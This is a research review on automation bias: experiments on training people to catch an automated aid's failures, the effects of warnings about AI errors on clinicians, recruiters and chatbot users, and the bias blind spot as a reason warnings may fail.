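The percentages imply 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The size of the reduction is much less certain, because a different result for one student would change a group's rate by about ten points. A recalculation from those counts puts the true reduction between roughly 20 and 80 percentage points.

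The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the thirteenth. In the warned-only group, 22.2 percent made an omission error, against 18.2 percent of the group that had trained for such misses. Experiencing one miss during the test had brought the warned-only students almost level with the trained group. The thirteenth fault might simply have been easier to spot than the tenth, but the trained group did equally well on both, which makes that less likely. The warned-only students had known since practice that the aid could fail and how to look for faults, but most of them did not catch a fault that the aid missed until it had already missed one during the test.

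The last fault came with a false diagnosis, and about 74 percent of the students followed it. The two groups did equally badly. Every student had already experienced at least two missed alarms, one of them on the fault immediately before, yet most accepted the false diagnosis without fully checking it. The students who rejected it had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings over the whole test, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it.

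### Why the benefit does not spread

Across the two experiments, experiencing a failure during practice made people check only for that kind of failure. People who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses but not the periods when it raised no alarm, and people who had seen missed alarms did the reverse.

This is partly because glancing at the readings in quiet periods differs from opening a few particular ones after an alarm to check whether they fit the diagnosis, so practice at one gives no practice at the other.

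The students' behavior was also fairly reasonable. In the second experiment, the aid had missed two faults in practice but had never misdiagnosed one, so a student who trusted its diagnoses but doubted it when it reported no fault was going by its record. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable to judge each function separately, since people who distrusted the whole aid after one kind of failure would waste effort checking the parts that work. However, the record from a short practice session gives no information about failures that have not happened yet.

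They conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. This is feasible for an aid that only sounds an alarm and gives a diagnosis, but harder for software that can fail in dozens of ways, some of which its makers have not foreseen. Varied failures may also be harder to learn from. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots, suggests from earlier research that people may adapt more easily to repeated failures of one type than to varied, less predictable ones.

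If trainers have time to demonstrate only one kind of failure, there is some reason to choose wrong advice over missing advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* compared the two in a similar simulation, after the aid had worked perfectly for several trials, and wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The Berlin figures don't allow a fair comparison, because the false diagnosis always came last and the students already had reason to expect a missed alarm.

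### One early failure

The largest of the Berlin experiments, the second that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, involved 88 engineering students. It tested whether a single failure of the aid is enough, and whether the effect fades when the aid is right again.

All the students practised with an aid that made no mistakes. They heard that it was highly but not perfectly reliable. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, specifies that the experimenters warned them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. For half the students, the real session opened with a false diagnosis. After that, the aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses, then a false one. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

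At the final false diagnosis, nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure made a commission error (20.4 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one (4.5 percent). Manzey and colleagues report a less than 3 percent probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 5 percent, so the evidence is moderate. The pattern is also less clear when the results are split by session length.

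| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the benefit came in the short sessions. In the long ones, the groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to show whether the protection had worn off after two hours.

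The records of checking are more favourable. In the long sessions, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0 percent. The gap did not shrink noticeably over the four half-hour blocks, and the more careful students were not detectably slower to deal with each fault. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the early failure kept checking at a nearly perfect level and so made commission errors less likely. The claim about checking is well supported, but the claim about errors is doubtful for the long sessions, where one group made three errors and the other made two. Some people open readings without taking them in, and the extra checking does not help them.

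### Trust comes back before checking drops

The students also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. In the long sessions, trust rose steadily among students who had seen no failure, then fell sharply when the aid failed at the end. Among students who saw a failure at the start, trust dropped immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their trust never reached the other group's level, and the second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

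The operators' trust in the aid was recovering, but they checked its output as much as before. An employer who surveyed them after an hour or two would have seen that trust returning and might have scheduled a refresher course before their behavior called for one. The mismatch can also run in the other direction. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), on how people revise their views of an AI system after feedback, warns that stated beliefs may change while reliance does not.

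Two hours is short compared with the years a reviewer will use the same aid. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects of experience develop over months and years at work, and that a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours.

In an experiment published in 2016, a different team left a week between training and test. Forty-five people practised a simulated control task for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. In the test, everyone encountered one failure of each type. Automation bias was very high when people who had practised with missed faults encountered a false diagnosis, so the limit that Bahner and colleagues found seems to hold after a week as well. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test. The differences in checking may not have disappeared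 too, since trust and checking diverged so much in Berlin, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the effects of a single day of training will last.

### Failures that nobody points out

Experiencing failures is not enough by itself to teach people to catch them on the job. Skitka's students met 12 failures in about an hour and still followed two thirds of the wrong directives. Their gauges reset themselves, so a student who missed an event might never find out. In Berlin, by contrast, the alarm stayed on when an operator accepted a false diagnosis, and the experimenter told trainees which faults they had missed.

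People who do not recognize an aid's failures can even learn to make the same errors instead of learning to watch for them. Vicente and colleagues (2025) asked participants to classify simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. One group received advice from an AI system that consistently misclassified one type of sample but was accurate on the rest, and the other group received no advice. Despite repeated exposure to the system's failures, the assisted group made more errors on that type of sample than the unassisted group, and continued to do so after the advice was removed.

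Exposure to an aid's failures probably helps because people discover that the aid was wrong, but in ordinary work they often do not find out. A radiologist may not learn for a year that the software left a tumour unmarked, and a recruiter may never learn that the software ranked a good applicant last. An organization that wants the benefit has to plant failures and tell people afterwards which ones they missed.

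The timing of the failures may also matter. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid whose reliability changed over time. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes. This is a reason to put failures into the first practice session, before people have settled on an opinion of the aid.

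### What the warned groups had not heard

These experiments cannot show that warnings have no effect, because every participant received one. Eight of the ten students who were only warned missed the tenth fault, but without the warning perhaps all ten would have. The experiments measure how much a real failure adds to a warning. A failure may add so much only because the warning, and hours of practice in finding faults by hand, had already taught people what to do.

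The groups also differed in what they knew about the aid. The warned-only students heard that failures might occur, then watched the aid get ten faults out of ten right. The others learned that it could miss faults altogether and had just missed two out of ten. This information, rather than the experience of being caught out, may explain some of the difference between the groups. But the warned-only students nearly caught up after a single miss, when they had seen the aid overlook only one fault in more than 20. This suggests that the miss itself mattered more than how often the aid missed faults.

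A third group could separate the two explanations. Its members would practise with a perfect aid, but the experimenter would tell them that the aid gives no alarm for about one fault in five and that they should look at the readings every minute, even when everything seems fine. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues included such a group, so their results are much stronger evidence against a vague warning than against a specific one.

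## The view that a plain warning can work

Other researchers argue that a much simpler remedy than planted failures can help. They think people will follow fewer of an AI system's mistakes if they have just read that it makes mistakes. Testing this requires a comparison group that gets no warning, which the Berlin experiments lacked. Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three such tests in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. The first two supported the claim, but the third, a repeat of the second, mostly did not.

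### One sentence about AI errors

The task comes from Vicente and colleagues, who used it in 2025 to show that people can adopt an AI system's mistakes. Participants imagine that they are clinicians and look at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The patient has a fictitious disease if one colour is in the majority and is healthy if the other is. The mixtures range from 80:20, which is obvious, to 60:40, which requires a closer look. After some practice, participants classify 60 samples with the AI's answer shown above each one, then 25 more without the AI.

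The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 samples, all of the same kind. In the second experiment, these were the samples with 60 percent dark cells. For half the participants, the AI called healthy patients ill (a false positive), and for the other half it missed the disease (a false negative).

Vicente and Matute recruited 198 people online for this experiment. All of them read that recommendations from AI systems can help to reduce human error. Half also read that these systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The warning included no instruction to check anything and no information about which samples to watch for.

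With the false-positive AI, warned participants erred on 15 percent of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 35 percent for unwarned participants. With the false-negative AI, the figures were 19 and 24 percent. If the warning had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise in about one in 200 experiments (F(1,194) = 7.95, p = .005). The warning appeared to help more with false positives, but the experiment did not show a reliable difference in its benefit between the two types of mistake.

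The test also covers five samples of the same kind that participants classified after the AI was off, when they had no advice to follow. For the ten assisted samples alone, the error rates were 17 percent with the warning and about 30 percent without it, according to a recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance (about one in 100), but the true benefit could be anywhere from 3 to 22 percentage points.

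The comparison may also slightly overstate the warning's effect. The unwarned group read only the sentence about reducing human error, which praises the AI. That praise could have made them less careful, which would explain some of the difference between the groups. Adding a group that read nothing about the AI's merits would have shown how much.

### The repeat experiment

Vicente and Matute registered their plan for the third experiment in advance, then repeated the second experiment with 243 new participants. They added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. They also displayed on the screen whether the AI was on or off.

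| Errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI on | 17% | 30% | – |
| Second experiment, AI off | 14% | 28% | – |
| Third experiment, AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Third experiment, AI off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the warning made no significant difference. Warned participants made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone. Almost anyone could classify the samples correctly without help, so nearly all of these errors came from seeing the AI's answer.

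The third experiment doesn't prove that the warning is useless, because with about 80 people in each group it had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one in the second experiment. Chance could also easily explain the difference between the two results. Combining them gives a reduction in the error rate of about 9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 16. If unwarned people using the AI make errors on about 32 percent of these samples and people without it on 4 percent, the warning removes about a third of the errors that the AI adds.

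Participants varied widely around these averages. If every warned participant in the third experiment had followed each wrong answer with the same 32 percent probability, individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 15 points, but the actual standard deviation was 38. Some people must have followed most of the AI's wrong answers, while many others followed few or none. An employer who gave this warning to ten reviewers might therefore still have two or three who accept nearly everything.

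The evidence that a warning helps is better for decisions made after the AI was switched off. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistake in their own later decisions. In the third experiment, they base this on the finding that unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. This argument is weak because the warned group's error rate was still more than double that of the people who had worked alone (15 percent against 6), and the test was strict enough to miss a difference of that size. But combining the direct comparisons between warned and unwarned people in both experiments gives a benefit of about 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This matters for reviewers who sometimes work without the aid, although it isn't a reduction in automation bias, since participants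 no longer had an aid to rely on.

### Giving people the error rate

The first experiment, with 175 university students, used a number instead of a general caution. One group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and its error rate on the samples the AI got wrong was 13 percent. That rate was 20 percent in the group that read that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct, and 29 percent in the group that read neither statement.

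Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate rather than the accuracy. The averages favour that wording, but the difference between the two groups that received a number could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was between the "20 percent wrong" group and the group that received no number, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted samples. Earlier studies that they cite have mixed results on wording. Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid, while Kim and Song found that people accepted less of an AI's advice when told either its accuracy or its error rate than when told neither.

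As in Skitka's baseline experiment, ignorance of the failure rate doesn't explain the errors. Students who had received no number followed the most wrong answers of the three groups, but afterwards they also gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI had been wrong. They estimated 22 percent, and the true figure was 17 percent.

### More checking, but not clearly better choices

The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues at first seems less encouraging. Participants who read a warning about errors opened about seven more detail pages for the first job than the control group did and rated their decisions higher, but they did not choose significantly more suitable applicants.

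The data give little support to the idea that the extra checking was wasted or that it only made people overconfident. Participants who opened more detail pages generally chose better applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. Even if that relation were entirely causal, seven extra pages would add only about a quarter of a suitable applicant to a selection of five. The warned group chose 0.29 more suitable applicants than the control group for the first job and 0.07 fewer for the second. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a gain of a quarter of an applicant.

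The higher self-ratings are also partly justified, because the warned group did check more and two of the four statements that participants rated were about checking. One was about whether they had considered all the information, and the other was about whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking them. The ratings would mislead only an employer who took them as proof of better hiring.

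The warning mainly changed how much people read about each applicant, rather than how many applicants they looked at. For the first job, the control group opened the main profile pages of 7.4 of the ten applicants on average, and the warned group opened 8.1. The extra pages that the warned group opened mostly gave further details about qualifications and personality. For the second job, the only statistically significant differences were in how much people read of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the planted mistakes could not be found.

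Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, tracked the order in which people clicked through the dashboard. Their data appear to come from the same experiment, since the participants, jobs and planted mistakes match, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. In 31 of 186 selections, the participant opened no applicant's profile, and all 31 contained mistakes. In the other 155, warned participants' choices were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the control group's, again about a quarter of an applicant out of five. The advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how many profile and detail pages people had opened, which would fit with the warning helping by leading people to open more of them.

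The result is less certain than it looks. The analysis treats each person's two selections as if they came from different people, which exaggerates its precision. It also leaves out selections made without opening a profile, which removes the people who relied on the dashboard most and who most need a warning.

Malin and colleagues also found that participants concentrated on the applicants the dashboard ranked highest. For each job, however, one of the three mistakes was a good applicant rated too low. Someone who responds to a warning by studying the top of the list more carefully may discover that a high-ranked applicant is unqualified, but will not discover the good applicant further down. A warning that told people to open at least two low-ranked profiles would address this problem more directly.

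### Telling people that they are responsible

A third group in the hiring experiment read about the law instead of about errors. Their instructions cited Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits decisions based solely on automated processing. Participants read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

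These participants reported feeling more responsible than the control group did, but they did not check significantly more. On average, they opened 10.5 detail pages for the first job, against 8.3 in the control group, and chose 4.16 suitable applicants out of five. The mild result is similar to what Skitka found when participants were ordered to verify, and some flight-simulator experiments on accountability also showed no benefit.

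Kupfer and colleagues conclude that organizations should tell people about system errors. But the experiment doesn't show that this works better than telling them about their responsibility. The warned group opened nearly five more detail pages than the responsibility group, but that gap could plausibly be due to chance. The warning was also the only one of the three instructions that said artificial intelligence had produced the ratings, so some people may have checked more simply because they distrust AI.

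### Why the results differ

The tissue experiments and the hiring experiment differ most in how easily a doubtful person could find the mistake. In the tissue experiments, the sample appeared directly below the AI's answer, so anyone who decided to ignore the answer could just look at the cells. People who judged the samples without AI were right about 96 percent of the time. The AI's mistake was also the same each time, so someone who noticed it once could avoid it on the remaining samples. In the hiring experiment, participants had to open the right profile, compare it with the job description, and notice, for example, that the dashboard had failed to recognize an academic title. Finding one mistake did not help them find the next.

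Correcting the AI takes no extra work in the tissue task either, because right and wrong answers each take one click. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so required extra effort. A warning may work better where disagreeing with the AI is easy than where it means redoing the job.

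The number of tasks may also matter. Participants in the tissue experiments only had to judge one sample at a time. The hiring participants had ten minutes to compare ten people, and Skitka's students had to keep a joystick steady while checking their gauges. Pilots and nurses work in conditions much closer to those in Skitka's study, so the tissue experiments probably show what a warning can achieve when reviewers have few other demands on their attention.

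Both teams gave the warning immediately before the task, so timing does not explain the difference. That timing does limit what an employer can learn from either result. Even within the roughly 13 minutes of the third tissue experiment, both warned and unwarned people made more errors on the second five samples the AI got wrong than on the first five. Neither team tested whether anyone remembered the warning the next day.

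People sometimes look in the wrong place when they check a model's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with the help of a language model, which gave explanations with some of its answers and links to sources with others. The explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while the links reduced reliance on wrong ones. A reader who responds to a warning by studying the model's explanation could therefore become more confident in a wrong answer, whereas one who opens the source might find the error.

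### Warnings on chatbots

Many people now see such a warning every day on a chatbot's page. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice made-up information from chatbots and similar systems. They concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined.

In one trial they describe, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, with or without the standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not change how the students used the advice. In another, Spearing and colleagues told people about the weaknesses of AI as a source of information. People's general trust in AI fell, but particular false statements written by AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. An organization that judged this warning by asking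 staff whether they trusted AI would have concluded that it worked.

More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. These descriptions are close to the specific warning that the Berlin experiments lacked, and the result suggests that people can sometimes learn where to look without experiencing a failure first. An organization can only provide such descriptions if it knows where its system fails, and it often will not know this for a new system.

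All of these warnings cover AI's errors, sometimes specific ones, but not people's tendency to over-rely on AI. Their mixed results therefore don't show whether Skitka's explanation of omission and commission errors would work on people who use modern AI. They also don't test the kind of awareness the EU's AI Act asks for.

### Whether people also reject good advice

A warning could reduce errors simply by making people ignore the aid, so an experiment needs to measure what happens to correct advice too.

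The warned participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments showed little sign of rejecting correct AI advice. In the second experiment, the AI was right on 50 of the 60 assisted samples. Of those 50, warned participants misjudged about 0.75 on average, and unwarned participants about 0.6. The figures for the third experiment were similar, at about 0.6 and 0.4. These small differences could easily be due to chance.

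However, the task made it hard to reject good advice, because most samples were so clear that people could see for themselves when the AI was right. People were also better at the task than the AI. In the third experiment, those who worked alone made about two errors in 60 samples, while both groups with AI made nearly four. Ignoring the AI completely would be the best policy in that situation, so a warning that made people do so would look like a success. Skitka's students, by contrast, did better overall with their aid than without it.

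When an aid is usually right, even a little unnecessary distrust can cancel a warning's benefit. Suppose an aid gives correct advice 94 times in 100, as in Skitka's baseline experiment, and a warning reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow by 9 percentage points. The warning would then prevent about one error in every 200 decisions. If it also led people to reject 0.6 percent of the correct advice, and to get those cases wrong, it would cause as many errors as it prevented. Vicente and Matute's data are not precise enough to rule out an effect that small. They caution that warnings can create too much distrust, citing a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

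In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this with harder questions. They gave 400 people two logic problems from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from a language model, and then answered again. Under every piece of advice, one group saw a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. The advice on the logic problems was correct half the time.

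For cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's, the researchers divided the rate at which people switched to correct advice by the rate at which they switched to wrong advice. A ratio above 1 means that people can tell good advice from bad. On the logic problems, the reminder raised this ratio significantly. People followed more of the correct advice as well as less of the wrong advice, so they had not merely become more suspicious. On the jar task, they gave the model's advice less weight overall but did not get better at telling which advice to follow.

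One possible reason is that people have everything they need to check the argument in a logic problem, but they can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The reminder did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. Each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that its effect might fade as people learn to ignore it. The students in Skitka's study saw the word "Verify" with every directive over four flights, and it did not reduce their errors.

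The acceptable amount of unnecessary rejection depends on what the reviewer does instead. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that community health workers lose little by rejecting a chatbot's correct answer, because they can fall back on their training and their supervisors, while acting on a wrong answer could mean giving a patient the wrong dose. On that reasoning, a warning that makes them somewhat too sceptical is still worth having. The reasoning is weaker for an alert that a prescribed drug is dangerous, because a doctor who wrongly dismisses it may give the patient the drug.

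## Whether people think the warning applies to them

One explanation for the limited effect of warnings is that reviewers believe them but assume they apply to other people. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases more readily in other people's judgment than in one's own. There is good evidence for it with many ordinary biases, such as judging attractive people too favourably, but much less evidence that it explains errors with automated aids, because hardly anyone has measured the blind spot and those errors together.

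### How people rate their own biases

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On average, the students rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

Some of that gap may just reflect what Stanford students think of the rest of the country. When another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, the gap fell from 1.44 points to 0.80, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. Reviewers who work alongside equally trained colleagues may likewise exempt themselves less than comparisons with the average American suggest.

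The students admitted to some bias, rating themselves slightly above the middle of the scale, which the questionnaire labelled "somewhat". A reviewer with a blind spot might therefore think that other people rely on the software too much more often, but still admit to doing so at times and so have a reason to check.

People don't see themselves as less prone than others to every failing. The 30 students rated themselves no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, which people usually notice in themselves, either at the time or when the deadline passes. In a survey at San Francisco's airport, 76 travellers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but equally susceptible to biases that are easier to notice. Most of the hard-to-notice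 biases were also more embarrassing, so the survey can't show whether people failed to see these biases in themselves or didn't want to admit them.

### Reading about a bias after showing it

Another of their studies comes closer to a workplace briefing, because people read about a bias they might just have shown. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page, they read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and then estimated how they would score on the most objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 expected to come out less favorably than they had rated themselves. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

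If only half of the 91 students were really better than average, at least 14 of those 60 were wrong. But nobody could tell which ones, and a student who was unusually dependable had no reason to change the rating. A briefing on automation bias has the same weakness, because telling reviewers that people in general over-rely on aids gives each reviewer little evidence about their own work. The study also had no group that answered without reading the description, so it doesn't show whether the description changed anyone's mind.

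In a further experiment, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score then rated the test as more valid than the other student did. Everyone read about people's tendency to think better of tests they have done well on, and saw both students' ratings. Students in those 15 pairs admitted that their own score had influenced their rating somewhat (3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they thought their partner's score had influenced their partner's rating more (4.30). When students were asked instead about a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller (3.67 for themselves against 4.07 for their partners) and could easily be due to chance.

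### Looking inward for signs of bias

Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, attributes the blind spot to the evidence people use to judge bias. To find out whether they are biased, people search their own thoughts and feelings. Many biases leave no sign there, so people find nothing and conclude that their judgment was sound. They cannot search other people's minds this way, so they judge others by their actions.

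Pronin describes an experiment that tested this by provoking a feeling that people could notice in themselves. Students at a selective American university read about a plan to mark down applicants from the northeastern United States. Students from the Northeast found the plan irritating and took this as a sign that they might be biased. But the experimenter had told some of them that the questionnaire's purple paper annoyed people. These students could blame the paper for their irritation, and they rated themselves as less biased than the other Northeasterners rated themselves. The difference was barely statistically significant.

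Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested the other half of the account, that people pay little attention to their own behavior. They told everyone who took the fake social intelligence test that their score was low. The test-takers talked aloud about whether the test was valid, rated it, and then judged whether their low score had biased the rating. Observers also judged the test-takers' bias. The more harshly a test-taker had rated the test, the more bias observers saw, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation between test-takers' ratings and their judgments of their own bias was 0.17, which was not statistically significant.

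Half the observers heard recordings of the test-takers' thoughts, but they saw no less bias than the other observers did. Only three of the 27 test-takers had voiced any suspicion that they might be biased, so the recordings gave observers little useful information. With such a small sample, the test-takers' true correlation could still be as high as about 0.5, so the experiment is weak evidence that they ignored their own behavior. A second experiment, on how people rated their own traits, found a similar pattern (correlations of 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for people rating themselves), which makes the result more believable.

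If the account is right, teaching people not to trust introspection should shrink the blind spot. Pronin and Kugler had some students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which people did not know what had influenced their behavior. Other students read an unrelated article. All of them then compared their own susceptibility to bias with their classmates', in what they thought was a separate study. Those who had read the unrelated article showed the usual blind spot, while those who had learned about introspection showed none.

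An organization could easily add this lesson to a briefing by telling reviewers that relying too much on the software may feel the same as agreeing with it. However, the experiment measured only how students rated themselves. People can learn to say they are as biased as everyone else without changing their judgments.

### Whether ability protects people

Organizations cannot avoid the problem by choosing clever reviewers. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports two studies in which the blind spot was no smaller, and if anything larger, in people with greater cognitive ability.

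The journalist Jonah Lehrer reported the findings of West and colleagues in the *New Yorker* as evidence that smart people are more susceptible to biases. But the LessWrong forum post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that West and colleagues wrote that most biases are less common among people with greater ability. A very able person who claims to be less biased than average may therefore be partly right, but their confidence is still a poor guide to whether they need the warning.

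### Advice and training

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a way to score the size of a person's bias blind spot. People read descriptions of 14 biases and rate from 1 to 7 how much they and the average American show each one. The score is their rating of the average American minus their rating of themselves, averaged over the 14 biases. Among 661 people, the average score was 1.48. None of the 14 biases involves relying on a machine.

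Scopelliti and colleagues tested whether people with a large blind spot take less advice. They asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate, participants saw what they believed was another participant's guess and could revise their own. On average, people with low blind spot scores moved 22 percent of the way towards the other guess, and people with high scores moved 16 percent. After guessing 10 pounds and seeing a guess of 20, the average person with a low score would move to 12.2 pounds, and the average person with a high score to 11.6.

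This small difference is in the wrong direction to explain commission errors. If reviewers treated software like any other adviser, those with a large blind spot would follow less of its wrong advice. But they may discount other people's guesses because they think those people are biased, and they may not think the same of software.

The training experiment tested 297 people on the habit of explaining behavior by personality when the situation explains it better, such as deciding that a nervous first-time bungee jumper is an anxious person. Half read a short article that described this error and how to correct it, and the other half read about something else. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to provoke the error. The training significantly reduced errors only among people with blind spot scores below 2.55. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may make bias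 harder to reduce.

Most people score below 2.55, so the training worked over most of the range. The published regression coefficients also suggest another reason why high scorers gained less. The figures below are a recalculation from those coefficients. (The article describes the scores as centred on their average, but the coefficients reproduce the reported average of 4.17 errors only with the original scores.)

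| Blind spot score | Errors without training, out of 9 | Errors with training, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

Without training, people with larger blind spots made fewer errors, so they were partly right to think themselves less prone to this bias than average. With training, everyone made about the same number, so people with larger blind spots improved less. They may have resisted the lesson to some extent, since 3.5 errors out of nine left plenty of room for improvement. But the experiment gives an employer little reason to think that reviewers with a large blind spot will make more errors than their colleagues after a briefing.

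### What this would mean for a reviewer

Suppose that a recruiter checks the output of software that ranks job applicants. On Pronin's account, a warning might fail as follows:

1. The recruiter hears in a briefing that people over-rely on such software, and believes it.
2. The software ranks an applicant last. The recruiter opens the file expecting a weak candidate, notices a gap in the work history, and agrees with the ranking.
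3. The recruiter wonders whether the ranking had any influence. They remember reading the file and noticing the gap, but they do not remember deferring to the software.
4. They conclude that the judgment was their own and that the briefing was about less careful colleagues.
5. They handle the next file in the same way. They never learn that the applicant was a good one, so nothing changes their mind.

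Experiments on other biases support the idea that people look inward, find no sign of bias and conclude that they are unbiased. Extending this to automated aids is an inference, and so is the further claim that it makes people check less. The airline pilots who shut down an engine and then stated the rule they had just broken fit this account, but nobody asked them whether they thought other pilots were more likely than they were to make the mistake.

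The blind spot is also a more plausible explanation for people who look at the evidence and still side with the aid than for people who knowingly take a shortcut. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert without opening the reference page probably knows that they skipped a step. The recruiter did open the file, so they have no skipped step to notice.

People may doubt that a general warning applies to them, which could help explain why experiencing a failure in training often works better than hearing about one. A trainee who has just accepted a false diagnosis has evidence from their own behavior, which is harder to dismiss than a statement about people in general.

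### Studies with AI advice

No published experiment appears to have measured both how prone reviewers think they are to automation bias and how many of the aid's errors they then miss, though two studies come close.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Participants first read advice for or against the sacrifice. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told only that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covered the 767 participants who could afterwards identify the adviser and the advice. Their judgments shifted towards the advice, whichever source they had been given.

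After reading advice on a dilemma, 80 percent of participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment said they would have made the same judgment without it, and 67 percent said the same of the other participants. The 80 percent could have been right, since many people would have held the same view anyway. But when the researchers worked out what participants thought they would have decided alone, the answers still depended on which advice they had read. Many people had apparently adopted the advice as their own opinion. Most also thought the advice had not changed other people's judgments, so they seem to have underestimated its influence on others as well as on themselves. Because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, the experiment cannot show whether people who feel immune to influence miss more errors.

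Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller (2025), in *The Effects of Judge's AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot*, measured the blind spot itself. In a pilot experiment, participants acted as managers deciding on promotions and received recommendations from either a biased or an unbiased algorithm. People with high blind spot scores were more likely to follow the biased recommendations. Heimbach and colleagues had expected otherwise, and the result conflicts with what Scopelliti and colleagues found for advice from other people. One possible reason is that people who distrust others' judgment see an algorithm as more objective. The pilot is the most direct evidence that the blind spot matters for automated advice, but its surprising result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The blind spot may also be correlated with another trait that leads people to trust algorithms.

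### Accepting the warning and still missing the error

Even if most reviewers have a blind spot, it may not be what causes their errors. A reviewer could accept that they are as prone to automation bias as anyone else and still miss a wrong recommendation. For example, people readily admit that they underestimate how long their work will take, and then underestimate it again. Pronin and colleagues write that they have had this experience themselves.

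West and colleagues found that people without a bias blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic cognitive biases. If automation bias works the same way, a briefing could persuade every reviewer that the warning applies to them without reducing their errors. Automation bias might be different, because a reviewer who accepts the warning can take a specific precaution, such as opening the file before looking at the ranking.

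The blind spot also cannot explain the mixed results of warnings about the machine, such as the one in Vicente and Matute's experiments, because people can act on these warnings without admitting any weakness of their own.

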